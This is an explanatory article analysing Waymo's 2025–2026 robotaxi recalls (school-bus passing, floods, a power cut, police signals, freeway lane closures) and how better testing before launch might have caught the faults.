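American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

The problem came from a software update dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles, but the update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation, again in Waymo's words.

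Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, about a week after the release had spread through the fleet. But the Field Safety Committee didn't approve a fix until October 30, and the last cars received it on November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and none of the incidents led to a collision. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 cars.

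The fix didn't end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by the time it complained to NHTSA. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24. A missing update can't explain the latest violation, on January 12, because Waymo had finished updating the fleet eight weeks earlier (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

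In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars in the mornings and afternoons, when children were using the buses, and was still asking in January. Suspending service for a few hours on school days would have been a modest restriction, and easy to lift once the fix had been shown to work.

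Waymo told Axios that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That may be true, since people illegally pass them too. But a software fault can affect a whole fleet, while one person ignoring a stop arm doesn't mean thousands of other drivers are about to do the same.

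Most of the incidents in NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the fix happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Claims Journal. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The cars may well have improved since then, but citations are an incomplete measure, because the first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

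NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica school. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, in contrast to Cruise's behaviour in 2023.

### Floods, a power cut and police signals

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists only this event, but the recall covered 3,791 cars because any of them might slow down for a flood on a faster road without stopping.

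Waymo restricted the fleet the same day by changing the cars' maps and adding weather controls to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. These limits were sensible, but they didn't make the cars better at handling a flood, so they work only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall report in May, and it is unclear how well the temporary limits have worked since.

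During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote staff could quickly answer. Waymo then changed the system so that cars would send fewer. Another large power cut would show whether the change works.

Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals came after one car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6, almost two weeks before filing the recall, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

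### Why didn't the fixes hold?

Part of the answer is that one kind of mistake can have several causes. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs, and the company improved how the cars learned about closures and reacted to them. In May, cars drove between cones from the next lane into a closed one, partly because the software gave too much weight to other hazards. Better information about ramps wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. But a car that drives into a closed lane is equally dangerous to road workers whatever the cause.

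The same is true of school buses. Waymo's update stopped the cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way. But at least one car passed a bus because a remote agent had given it wrong information, and better priorities in the software wouldn't have prevented that.

Many of these faults also came from what the cars did after detecting the danger. The car in April detected the flood, and other cars stopped for school buses but then drove on. Better cameras can't fix this kind of error. Engineers have to decide which of two reasonable rules should take priority, such as "don't block a bus" or "stay stopped for a school bus", and each change may affect situations they weren't considering. The school-bus fault began when a change to the cars' predictions broke a rule that had worked before.

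It is also hard to tell when a fix has worked. Accounts of the autumn recall begin on October 1, more than three months after the cars returned to the freeways, so the June update may have seemed successful all summer. Perhaps by October the cars were driving more on freeways, were meeting different kinds of roadworks, or had received a later update that undid some of the improvement. If the summer was free of such entries, waiting another month before reopening the freeways wouldn't have exposed the problem.

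Waymo could have reopened them more gradually, for example by starting with daytime trips or keeping its cars off any stretch with planned roadworks. Its November 6 update was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but by then they had already driven into several.

### Could tests before launch have found these faults?

Waymo could probably have caught the school-bus fault in testing. Engineers can test every new release in simulation with a stopped bus, and they can also borrow a real one. Waymo tested its software with the Austin district's buses only in December 2025, after the violations. The cars often stopped correctly and made their mistake afterwards, so a test had to continue until the bus put its stop arm away.

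A test could also have found the flood fault. Engineers could have flooded part of a closed course and driven a car towards it at 40 mph, but only if someone had thought of the situation first. Waiting for floods in ordinary driving would have been a poor way to find it, since the recall covered systems dating back to March 2022 and Waymo reported just one event.

Freeway roadworks are harder because crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many different ways. But the closures that caused trouble for the cars in Phoenix were planned in advance. Waymo could have sent cars with safety drivers to hundreds of planned closures before it opened freeway rides to the public. Its employees had been taking driverless freeway rides for 22 months by then, though nobody outside the company knows how many closures they encountered.

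How engineers score a test can also hide this fault. When Waymo simulated safety drivers' takeovers, it checked for contact with other road users, so a car that drove into an empty closed lane would count as harmless. Waymo's separate check on traffic rules should have caught the fault if it covered enough closures.

A large power cut is difficult to stage, but Waymo could have simulated hundreds of cars requesting help at once, without driving any test miles, and measured how long the staff took to answer.

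### Waymo's defence

Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, and it called the freeway incidents largely isolated. It also points to its low overall crash rates and describes recalls as a normal part of improving its cars.

The absence of collisions is good news, but it's weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. The cars entered closed lanes 11 times between October 1 and November 9 without hitting anything. If each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, they would still have had about a 9% chance of getting through all 11:

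0.8^11 = 0.086

The evidence is even weaker because several cars entered the same closures. The fault also came back after three rounds of corrections in seven months, so calling it "isolated" understates the problem.

The impressive overall record supports the DMV's decision to leave the cars on city streets. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving, so it gives the DMV little reason to let the cars return to freeways.
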